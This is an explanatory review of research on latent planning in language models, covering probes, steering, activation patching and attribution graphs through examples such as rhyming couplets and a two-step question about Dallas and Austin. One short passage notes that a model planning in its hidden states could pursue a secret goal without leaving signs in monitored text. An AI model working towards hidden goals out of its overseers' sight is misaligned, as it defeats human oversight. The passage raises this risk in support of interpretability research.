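# Forward planning inside language models: the evidence from circuit tracing, probing and intervention

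## What planning means for a model that writes one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write a paragraph, a program repeatedly picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. This process doesn't require the network to compute anything about the end of a sentence while it produces the beginning. But the internal activity of some models contains information about words that appear in the output only several tokens later, and in some cases researchers have shown that this information helps cause the model to produce those words. They call this latent or implicit planning, which happens in the network's internal activity and never appears in the text. A model can also plan explicitly by writing out the steps before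 it takes them.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. These networks turn the token at each position in the text into its own vector (a long list of numbers), then update that vector in a series of layers. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

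Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, and the MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron") processes the information within one position. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to what is already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts this in one line, where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$:

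$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so whatever layer 5 adds is still there for layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

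Attention works in one direction only. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it, a unit of attention at position $i$ computes a weighted sum over positions $j \leq i$:

$$\text{Attn}_i = \sum_{j \leq i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the weight $a_{i,j}$ sets how much position $i$ takes from it, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what gets copied. The sum excludes positions after $i$, so the vectors at earlier positions stay the same when new tokens arrive, and every later position can read them. If, at the end of a line of verse, the network computes something about a coming word, that result remains available for each token of the next line. This is how a plan could persist in a system that otherwise does a fresh and fixed amount of computation for every token.

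Developers train language models to predict the next token, but training can also favor computation that helps only several tokens later. Because later positions read from earlier ones, training also adjusts the computation at an early position according to the errors it causes further on, as *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) makes explicit. How often this produces planning is an empirical question.

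### Two ways to write the second line of a couplet

The standard test case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the first line.

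One hypothesis is that the model improvises. It writes "His hunger was like a starving" as a plausible continuation, without representing any particular ending. It selects "rabbit" only at the last word, because "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and because the mentions of carrots and hunger favour an animal that eats carrots. The other hypothesis is that the model represents "rabbit" before the second line begins, and that this representation then raises the probability of words that lead up to it, such as "like a". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected the first hypothesis to be right, guessing that the model wrote word by word "without much forethought until the end of the line".

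That was a sensible guess, but next-token training gives some reason to expect the second. In a forum discussion of that work, one of the researchers gives the example of asking what someone who studies the stars is called. To predict the "An" in "An astronomer" well, a model must compute something about the token that follows, because "An" is right only if the next word starts with a vowel.

A model can write the same couplet whether it plans the rhyme or improvises, so the output alone can't show which it did. The two hypotheses predict different results when a researcher removes any representation of "rabbit" from the network at the end of the first line. If the model improvises, the second line should stay the same. If it plans, "rabbit" should disappear from the second line, and the words before it should change as well.

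A third possibility is that the model follows word correlations that happen to lead to the rhyme. *Anticipation in LLMs*, a forum post about the older model GPT-3, points out that in rhymed verse a line that follows "true" tends to contain the sort of words that come before "you". A model could learn this correlation and favour those words without representing "you" at all. Once it has written a few of them, "you" becomes the likely ending, so the middle of the line is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. Ruling this out requires showing that an internal representation of the ending caused the middle, not just that the middle suits the ending.

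Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model from Google, and concluded that it improvises. So the answer probably differs between language models, and any comparison between them depends on what counts as planning.

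### Forward planning and backward planning

The definition with the sharpest edges comes from Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Take a model that has read an input of $n$ tokens. It engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of some token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write $t$ at position $n + k$, where $k > 1$. The planned target has to lie beyond the very next token.
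2. Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write a context that licenses $t$, meaning words after which $t$ fits.

Both conditions are deliberately about causes. Several earlier studies had treated the ability to predict a model's later words from its hidden states as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that this standard is far too easy to meet. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, one could probably predict many of its future tokens from its internal activity, even though the task requires no planning.

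Their example for the second condition is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". When the model has read as far as "Texas", "Austin" is two tokens ahead, so $k = 2$. The text already contains all the information needed to retrieve "Austin", and the model may well represent it at the "Texas" position. If deleting this representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, the first condition holds, because an early representation caused a later word.

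Now look at "is". A model that had never learned the capital of Texas would still write "is" at that point, because the grammar of the sentence calls for it. Deleting the "Austin" representation would therefore, in all likelihood, leave "is" where it was. The network retrieved a fact early and used it late, and the fact did nothing to shape the word in between. That is forward planning without backward planning, and under this definition it does not amount to latent planning. (Hanna and Ameisen present this as a thought experiment; they did not measure it.)

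One of the prompts that was actually tested is "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The next word is again "is", followed by "1", but this time the verb depends on the number, since two remaining dogs would require "are". If a representation of "1" makes the model write "is" here, then it causes the later word and also leads the model to choose a verb that fits that word, so both conditions hold.

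This strictness makes the definition harder to apply. It is fairly easy to check whether "is" agrees with "1", but much harder to check whether half a line of verse licenses "rabbit", because the same words would also license many other endings. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that their second condition is the harder one to quantify.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use the same two terms somewhat differently. They define forward planning as creating, at an earlier position, representations that encode properties of a later goal token, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the tokens in between. They call planning successful only if the representations causally affect whether the goal token appears and the tokens in between make it more likely. If a network represents a rhyme but does not use it, Maar and colleagues would count this as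 unsuccessful forward planning, while Hanna and Ameisen would not count it as forward planning at all.

Their wording also allows targets that are less specific than a word. Much of their work concerns rhyme families, such as all the words ending in "-ight". After a first line that ends in "wing", the model Gemma2 9B wrote a second line ending in "where true joy will sing". When the researchers pushed its internal state towards "-ight", it wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead. The target was a sound, but the model still produced words that lead naturally to one member of the family, "light". Hanna and Ameisen allow for this in principle, since their $t$ can be a concept, and their couplet experiments manipulate rhyme sounds too.

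Nainani and colleagues propose a third definition, designed to be applied semi-automatically to many prompts. They look for an internal feature that points towards a future token and subtract it at an earlier position. They count the case as planning if the subtraction changes the next token, changes at least one intermediate token, and removes the future token from the output. They don't check whether the original intermediate tokens suited the future token. Because a crude disturbance can also change words, they exclude cases where the output becomes nonsense. They also exclude cases where the future token already appears in the prompt.

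All three definitions should agree on the Texas sentence, because "is" would survive the deletion. The published conclusions about couplets differ. Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as a universal mechanism, present in models from 1 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network) upwards. Hanna and Ameisen find that even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model seldom plans more than a few words ahead. Some of this gap likely comes from differences in definitions and in how each group tests for backward planning, so the two papers should not be read as flatly contradicting each other.

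### Four tools for finding a planned word

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information, such as the coming rhyme, from a model's hidden states. If it does well on new examples, the information is present at that layer and position, but the model may not use it. For example, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters encode information about the rhyme at the line break, but what they write depends on the last word of the first line.

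Features are directions or learned units in a model's activity that tend to stand for one recognisable concept. Individual neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train an auxiliary network, such as a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a well-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images. Features let researchers see which concepts are active without deciding in advance what to look for, and attribution graphs show how features influence one another on a given prompt. A feature's label is still a human guess, based on the texts that activate it most.

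Researchers test such guesses by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activity, or scaling a feature up or down, while the model runs. To steer rhymes, Maar and colleagues average the hidden state over first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average over lines that rhyme with "sick", and add a multiple of the difference at a single token. If the output changes as predicted, the direction has causal influence. How much this reveals about ordinary operation depends on the strength of the intervention. When researchers held the Golden Gate feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude said it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can control the output, but reveals little about how much it does so at normal levels.

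Activation patching replaces a hidden state with the one from a run on a different prompt. One could take the state at the line break after a first line ending in "night", copy it into the run about the carrot, and see whether the second line now rhymes with "night". If it does, that layer and position is a planning site, meaning its contents causally determine the planned target. The patched state comes from an ordinary run, so it tends to be less artificial than a strong steering vector, but patching also copies everything else in that state. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that patching, like steering, tests a causal role only for a specified range of inputs, so a result on couplets doesn't establish the same role in other kinds of text.

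If researchers can find the representation of a planned word and replace it, and the model then writes towards the new word, they have redirected a small piece of its behaviour without retraining it. A 2022 proposal called "retargeting the search" is to do roughly the same with the goals of an AI system. Latent planning is also a reason to want such control. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model that plans well in its hidden states could work towards a secret goal without leaving any sign in the text that people monitor.

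## Decoding future words from hidden states

Before anyone traced circuits for planned words, researchers tried to predict a model's later output from its hidden states. These studies are the oldest evidence on latent planning, and they cover many kinds of text besides couplets. Most are observational, though, so they can't show that a model uses the information researchers find.

### From the next few tokens to the whole answer

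In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much a single hidden state contains about the tokens after the next one. They studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York". The hidden state at "in" has to produce "New", and the question is whether it also contains information about "York".

The researchers tried two kinds of readout. In the first, they trained a linear map to turn the state at "in" into the later prediction. In the second, they ran the model on an unrelated prompt, such as a request to "tell me more about" something, replaced the state at the last token with the one from "in", and checked whether the model continued with "New York". The version that worked best replaced the words in that prompt with ten vectors optimised to draw out information about later tokens.

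The test used 1,000 positions from the Pile, GPT-J's training dataset. At its best layer, the optimised prompt correctly predicted the token two places ahead more than 48% of the time. The linear maps were right 20% to 30% of the time for every kind of token except numbers, where they did worse. A baseline built from counts of token pairs was right 20.1% of the time.

That baseline matters because the transplant method also gives the model the token in between, so it sees "New" before it has to predict "York". Some of the 48% therefore comes from "New" alone, and the pair counts give a rough idea of how much. Most of the rest presumably comes from the transplanted state, since the same ten vectors are used for every test case and can't contain the answer to any particular one.

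Accuracy for later tokens peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the immediate next token peaked at the last layer. It was no higher for multi-token names than for other text (44% for the token two places ahead), so the effect isn't limited to completing names. Accuracy depended heavily on GPT-J's confidence in its next token, and was 26% when that confidence was below 30% and 95% when it was above 90%. The researchers also kept only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Much of the text they decoded was therefore probably almost fixed already. Pal and colleagues don't describe any of these results as planning.

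*ParaScopes* (2025) extends decoding from single tokens to the next paragraph. It defines a "residual stream decoder" as any method that reconstructs future content from current activity better than chance, and a ParaScope as such a decoder for the next paragraph or section. According to Hanna and Ameisen, Pochinkov takes the residual stream when a model is about to start a new paragraph and transplants it into another prompt to see whether the new paragraph's topic can be recovered. They count this among the studies that treat successful decoding as planning. That seems a little harsh, because the definition in *ParaScopes* is meant to "sidestep debates" about whether models plan, and concerns only what information is present.

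Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, do claim planning. They recorded a model's hidden states at the moment it finished reading a prompt, let it write its whole response, and then trained small neural networks to predict a property of the response from the recorded states. In their notation, the probe is a function

$$h_\theta(\mathbf{H}^l_{\mathbf{x}}) \to g(\mathbf{y})$$

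where $\mathbf{H}^l_{\mathbf{x}}$ is the state at layer $l$ after the prompt $\mathbf{x}$, and $g(\mathbf{y})$ is the property of the response $\mathbf{y}$. If the predictions are non-trivial, they conclude that the model exhibits "response planning".

They chose six properties that the first token of the response doesn't settle:

- the length of the response in tokens
- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem
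- which animal the model introduces into a story
- which option it picks in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasons
- whether its answer to a hard question is correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement matches the truth

The main experiments covered eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, half of them base models and half tuned to follow instructions. The probes' predictions correlated with the actual lengths and step counts, and beat random guessing on the other four properties. Probes trained on one dataset still worked on another, but less accurately. Within a model family, probes did better on larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, but this pattern didn't hold across families.

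When Dong and colleagues asked base models to state the length of their responses in advance, the estimates barely correlated with the real lengths. Most of the tuned models did only marginally better, and the probes did much better than either group.

The researchers also used probes to track the animal and the answer's correctness while the model was writing. The probes' accuracy started high, fell in the middle of the response and rose again towards the end. The researchers interpret this as the model starting with a plan, writing locally, token by token, for a stretch, and then returning to the plan. But they reused their existing probes at these later positions, so the dip may only mean that the network encodes the same information differently there, or leaves it at earlier positions, where attention can still retrieve it.

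### Information that the model does not use

Hanna and Ameisen's objection about the model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 also applies to Dong and colleagues' tasks, though it is harder to see in them.

Harder maths problems take more steps to solve, and the hidden state at the end of the prompt surely contains some information about difficulty. That information helps a probe predict the number of steps whether or not the model has planned how many to take. Similarly, a model that gets a medical question wrong presumably didn't plan to, so a probe that predicts the error has more likely detected that the question is difficult. Comparing the probe with random guessing can't rule this out. A better baseline would be a classifier that sees the text of the prompt but none of the model's hidden states.

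A probe can also compute part of its prediction itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. Dong and colleagues had the models always pick the most probable token, which makes the response a fixed function of the prompt. A powerful enough probe could then, in principle, predict anything about the response by repeating the model's computation. Their probes were small, and performance stopped improving before they reached 128 hidden units, so the probes' own computation probably doesn't explain much of the result.

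The more serious problem is that a probe can decode information the model doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen point to earlier work where this happened, and *Where's the Plan?* found the same problem with its rhyme probes in most of the models it tested. Dong and colleagues leave the problem open, naming the causal relationship between these representations and the output as a primary challenge for future work.

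Hanna and Ameisen ran a causal test on the story task, perhaps the fairest choice because the prompt leaves the animal open. They took the first sentences of 1,000 short stories, asked each model to continue with one sentence that introduces a new animal, and kept the cases with the four most common animals (typically 600 or more). They trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first, similar to the original result. F1 combines precision and recall, and guessing among four equally common animals would give about 0.25. Probes on the Qwen-3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters came close to 0.6, and those on the other Qwen-3 models stayed below 0.5.

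Next they paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They patched the second prompt's last-token state into the run on the first at every layer, which replaced every state at that position where the probe had found the animal. If those states determine the animal, the model should then write the second prompt's animal. Every model tested did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%.

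This is good evidence that the state Dong and colleagues probe mostly doesn't determine the animal, but weaker evidence that the model has no plan, because the patch changes only one position. While writing the next sentence, the model can still attend to the rest of the original prompt and arrive at the same animal from there. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that if several features matter, a strong effect would require intervening on all of them. They also report that the patch worked better on Llama-3-8B, the only model both studies tested, than on the Qwen models.

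They have a separate reason to doubt that these stories involve planning. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage. Many animals are small and curious, so the words before "fox" don't prepare for a fox in particular. Even if an early state caused the model to choose "fox", the example would not meet their requirement of backward planning.

### How far ahead, and how many alternatives

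Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, share the distrust of probes and replace them with a measure of shared information. They first compress a block of hidden states into one of a limited number of codes, using an auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct the states from the code. They do this for two blocks, $A$ and $B$, over a whole dataset, count how often each pair of codes occurs together, and compute the mutual information

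$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The mutual information between the codes is zero if they are independent, and grows the more one code reveals about the other. The method doesn't train a classifier to predict a chosen label, so there is no risk of mistaking what a probe has learned for what the model encodes. However, the compression discards a lot of information, and the researchers compare the values only within one experiment. They state that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning.

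One study estimates a planning horizon by measuring how much information the states from reading the prompt share with the final-layer state from which the model picks each later token. It trained small models with the GPT-3 Small architecture. On an artificial grammar, where local rules strongly influence the next token, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth generated token.

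The results differed for path-finding, where the prompt lists the edges of a graph in random order and the model has to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The shared information stayed comparatively high for later nodes on the path. In the short version of the task, the prompt states contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal. They also note that the list of edges leaves less uncertainty about the last intermediate node, which might explain much of the pattern without any backward search.

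Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. For the cases that a model solved, the researchers compared how much the prompt states revealed about the correct path that the model did not take with how much they revealed about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that they revealed more about the unused correct path. They ran this for models trained in the usual way and for models trained to predict several coming tokens at once:

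| Training | Task | Ratio, unused correct path to decoy | Share of paths solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Short paths | 7.60 | 92% |
| Several tokens | Short paths | 6.29 | 88% |
| Next token | Long paths | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | Long paths | 1.82 | 85% |

The hidden states contain information about a valid route that never appears in the output. This suggests that the models are more sophisticated than simple next-token guessers, but it is also a reason not to treat every decodable continuation as a plan. A probe could recover the unused route because the network does represent it, but a prediction based on that route would be wrong about what the model writes.

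### What training rewards

None of these studies explains why hidden states contain information about later tokens. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. Under "pre-caching", the network computes something at one position because it will be useful at later positions, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. Under "breadcrumbs", the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

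The difference can be read off the training signal. Write $\ell_j$ for the prediction error at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ for the copy of the network's weights in use at position $i$ (all copies are identical in practice). The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $j > i$ change the computation at a position to improve later predictions, and only these encourage pre-caching. The researchers trained "myopic" models without the $j > i$ terms. If a myopic model does clearly worse than an ordinary one, the ordinary one benefits from pre-caching.

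One synthetic task requires a transformer to compute information before it is needed. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. With the switch off, it should output $x_n$. With the switch on, it should output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. The efficient method is to compute each sine when its number arrives, even though the model doesn't need it at that position. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to do this, with normalised errors between 0.003 and 0.096. Myopic transformers, which are not trained to compute information for later positions, had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error from always answering zero.

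In one setting the switch was on only 1% of the time, so about 90% of the sines were never needed ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$), but the ordinary model still computed them. The probe evidence is unusually clear because $\sin(10x)$ has almost no linear relationship with $x$, so a linear probe that finds the sine can't have calculated it from the input.

The effect was much smaller in ordinary language. The researchers trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, against 5.33 for a model given only the current token. By that measure, the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, so at this scale breadcrumbs explain most of what earlier positions contribute.

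The gap grew with model size in the Pythia family, though the largest model tested had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The myopic Pythia models started as ordinary trained models and then received myopic training, so part of the gap may reflect how quickly a model adjusts to the change.

A model with a small gap may still plan, at least in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. If a network represents "astronomer" and this leads it to write "An", the representation helps with the next token. It would count as a breadcrumb under Wu and colleagues' test, but it is also a clear candidate for backward planning. A rhyme word that the network computes at the line break but doesn't need until the end of the next line would count as pre-caching.

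Teacher forcing may also weaken the pressure to plan. During pre-training, a model always continues from the real text, never from its own output. Suppose the text reads "an accountant" and the model puts most of its probability on "a". The model is penalized for that one token, but it then receives the correct "an", so the mistake doesn't affect its prediction of "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen take this point from Bachmann and Nagarajan's 2024 paper on the pitfalls of next-token prediction, and suggest that it helps explain why planning appears only in larger models.

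In path-finding, the hard decision is the first step, because it determines whether the path reaches the goal. Once the training text supplies the correct first node, the model can often find the next one by following an edge from it, without using the goal. Most tokens in the path therefore train it to follow edges rather than look ahead. The long-path results in the table fit this account, since training on several tokens at once raised the share of solved paths from 60% to 85%. The short-path results do not fit it, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues find no consistent difference between the two kinds of training overall.

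Teacher forcing doesn't remove the terms with $j > i$, so pre-training can still reward a network for storing information that it will need later. But it can't reward the network for choosing the current word so that a later one will fit, because the text has already fixed both. A model learns to do this only indirectly, by imitating writers who chose "an" because they were about to write "accountant".

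In reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs, the model writes a complete answer, continuing from whatever it has already written, and receives a reward for the result. If it writes "a" too early, it has to produce an ungrammatical phrase or switch to a different word, which can affect the reward. Hanna and Ameisen hypothesize that models trained this way may face more pressure to plan. Comparing the same model before and after such training, using causal tests as well as probes, would test this directly.

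## Attribution graphs and the unspoken middle step of two-step questions

Probing starts from a hidden state and looks for information about later text. In circuit tracing, researchers start with a word the model has produced and work backwards through the network, looking for the features that contributed to it and whatever activated those features. Anthropic's researchers used this method to find planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it is easier to follow on a question that takes two steps to answer.

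Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first, but "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model might also identify the state internally, or it might have seen enough similar sentences in training to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

### A readable substitute for the MLP layers

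*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. The method avoids single neurons because they are hard to interpret. The usual explanation for this difficulty is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them.

The researchers therefore use features from a variant of the transcoder, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of that layer's features are

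$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. The transcoder then estimates the real MLP output at layer $\ell$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training penalizes the gap between this estimate and the real output. It also penalizes feature activity, so that only a few features are active at a time. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its estimates are far from perfect, with a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%.

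Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder introduces errors that build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on a small 18-layer model, testing it on prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. With their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's about half the time, which isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer.

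So researchers build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error node, a correction for exactly what the transcoder got wrong. Error nodes influence the rest of the computation, but researchers can't interpret them or trace where they came from. The local model also reuses the original model's attention patterns (the weights that set how much each position takes from each earlier one) and the scaling factors that normalize its vectors, and treats both as constants.

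On that one prompt, the local replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original model, but it may compute that output differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

### From features to a graph

With attention and normalization held constant, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

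$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source. The number $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from the source's output to the target's input, including those that attention carries from one position to another. The total input to the target, before JumpReLU applies its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature has four inputs:

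| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Feature for an unrelated topic | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Error node | | | 0.3 |

The total is 3.0, so the feature is active if the threshold is 1.5. Switching off "Texas" lowers the total to 1.0, which makes the feature inactive. An attribution graph lets researchers make this kind of prediction. Real graphs also include the prompt's tokens as starting points and the model's likely next tokens as end points.

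Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They first estimate how much each node influences the output through every possible path. To do this, they take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of every node on every other is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

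where $M$ covers direct edges, $M^2$ covers paths with two edges, and so on. They then drop the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. The default settings cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers label each feature and group features with similar roles by hand. For a prompt about the acronym of a made-up organisation with "Digital" in its name, three features responded to that word in different contexts. The researchers treated the three as one because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed, so a simplified diagram with a box marked "Texas" depends heavily on human judgment.

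All of this describes the replacement model. To test whether the original model works the same way, the researchers change its activity along the directions of the relevant features. They usually push a group of features to the opposite of its normal value rather than to zero. If the graph is right, later features and the output should change as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring any of these effects, which makes it harder to fit the story to the results. But some of the checks can't fail, because each intervention blocks indirect effects within the range of layers it covers. Changes in other features within that range are therefore guaranteed to match the direct effects in the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in what the model writes as their most important evidence.

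### Where the graphs fall short

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter. The researchers call them existence proofs, which show that a mechanism occurs in some contexts but not how often.

The biggest gap in attribution graphs is that they don't explain attention. A graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows which information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. For example, if a text mentions Aunt Sally and "Aunt" appears again later, the model adds "Sally", and the graph traces this back to the earlier "Sally". That is correct but not very informative, because it doesn't show how the model found the word that had followed "Aunt" before. The researchers had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the end of World War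 II, where the graph left out the step that identified 1945 as the right answer. Their interventions don't fill this gap, because they also hold attention fixed. Later work from the same group has begun to decompose attention.

Error nodes can also hide the answer. When someone asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Claude refused, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

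A graph can also contain paths that don't exist in the original model, because the transcoder learns to reproduce each MLP layer's output and might do so by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graph predicts the effect of deleting one feature on the activity of another, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

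*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that cross-layer transcoders can represent a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations, a failure that matters especially for two-step questions. They did this in a toy model whose true circuit the researchers knew. A single early feature can stand in for a series of steps because it can write to every later layer, and the sparsity penalties commonly used in training can encourage this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

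Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where features for Copenhagen activated a feature for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder didn't show this back-and-forth.

If this bias is common, it would make models that reason in steps appear to take shortcuts. A middle step that appears in such a graph would then be somewhat better supported than a shortcut that appears in one.

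### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas question, the "Dallas" features activate a group of "Texas" features. Separately, the "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes saying the name of a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together promote "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps, alongside a shortcut that goes directly from Dallas to Austin. The shortcut is less certain than the two-step reasoning because of the bias in cross-layer transcoders.

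The researchers inhibited the feature groups one at a time in the original model, and the results fit the graph. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced activity in "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely changed "say a capital", and the model then named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but barely changed "Texas". When "say a capital" was suppressed directly, the model continued with something other than a capital. Separate parts of the network therefore seem to handle which state the question is about and what the question asks for.

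These results show that the features matter, but a model might also give a wrong answer because the intervention damaged it. Swapping features is a stricter test because it should produce one specific new answer. The researchers traced the same question with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found matching groups of features for California and Sacramento. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

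Other replacements also worked, but some, all of them places that aren't U.S. states, needed a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the circuit the prompt had set up.

"Texas" is a step towards the answer rather than a planned target, because the model never writes it, whereas it does go on to write a planned rhyme. "Texas" helps the model choose "Austin", which is the very next token, so nothing here meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning. In both cases, though, researchers can find a concept that isn't in the text so far, replace it, and predictably change what the model writes.

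Whether a model treats a result as an intermediate step or as the answer may depend more on context than on how the result is represented. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which it correctly completed with 27. The features for "4 + 5" pushed the model to output "9", but they also fed a later computation that used 9 to reach 27, because other features indicated that the expression continued. Representing an intermediate result can apparently also push the model to output it, and the rest of the network then has to override that push.

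### The same steps in individual neurons

Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions of the attribution-graph work by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. This check isn't entirely independent because Anthropic took part. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), at Transluce and Stanford, provide a more independent one in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and didn't use a transcoder.

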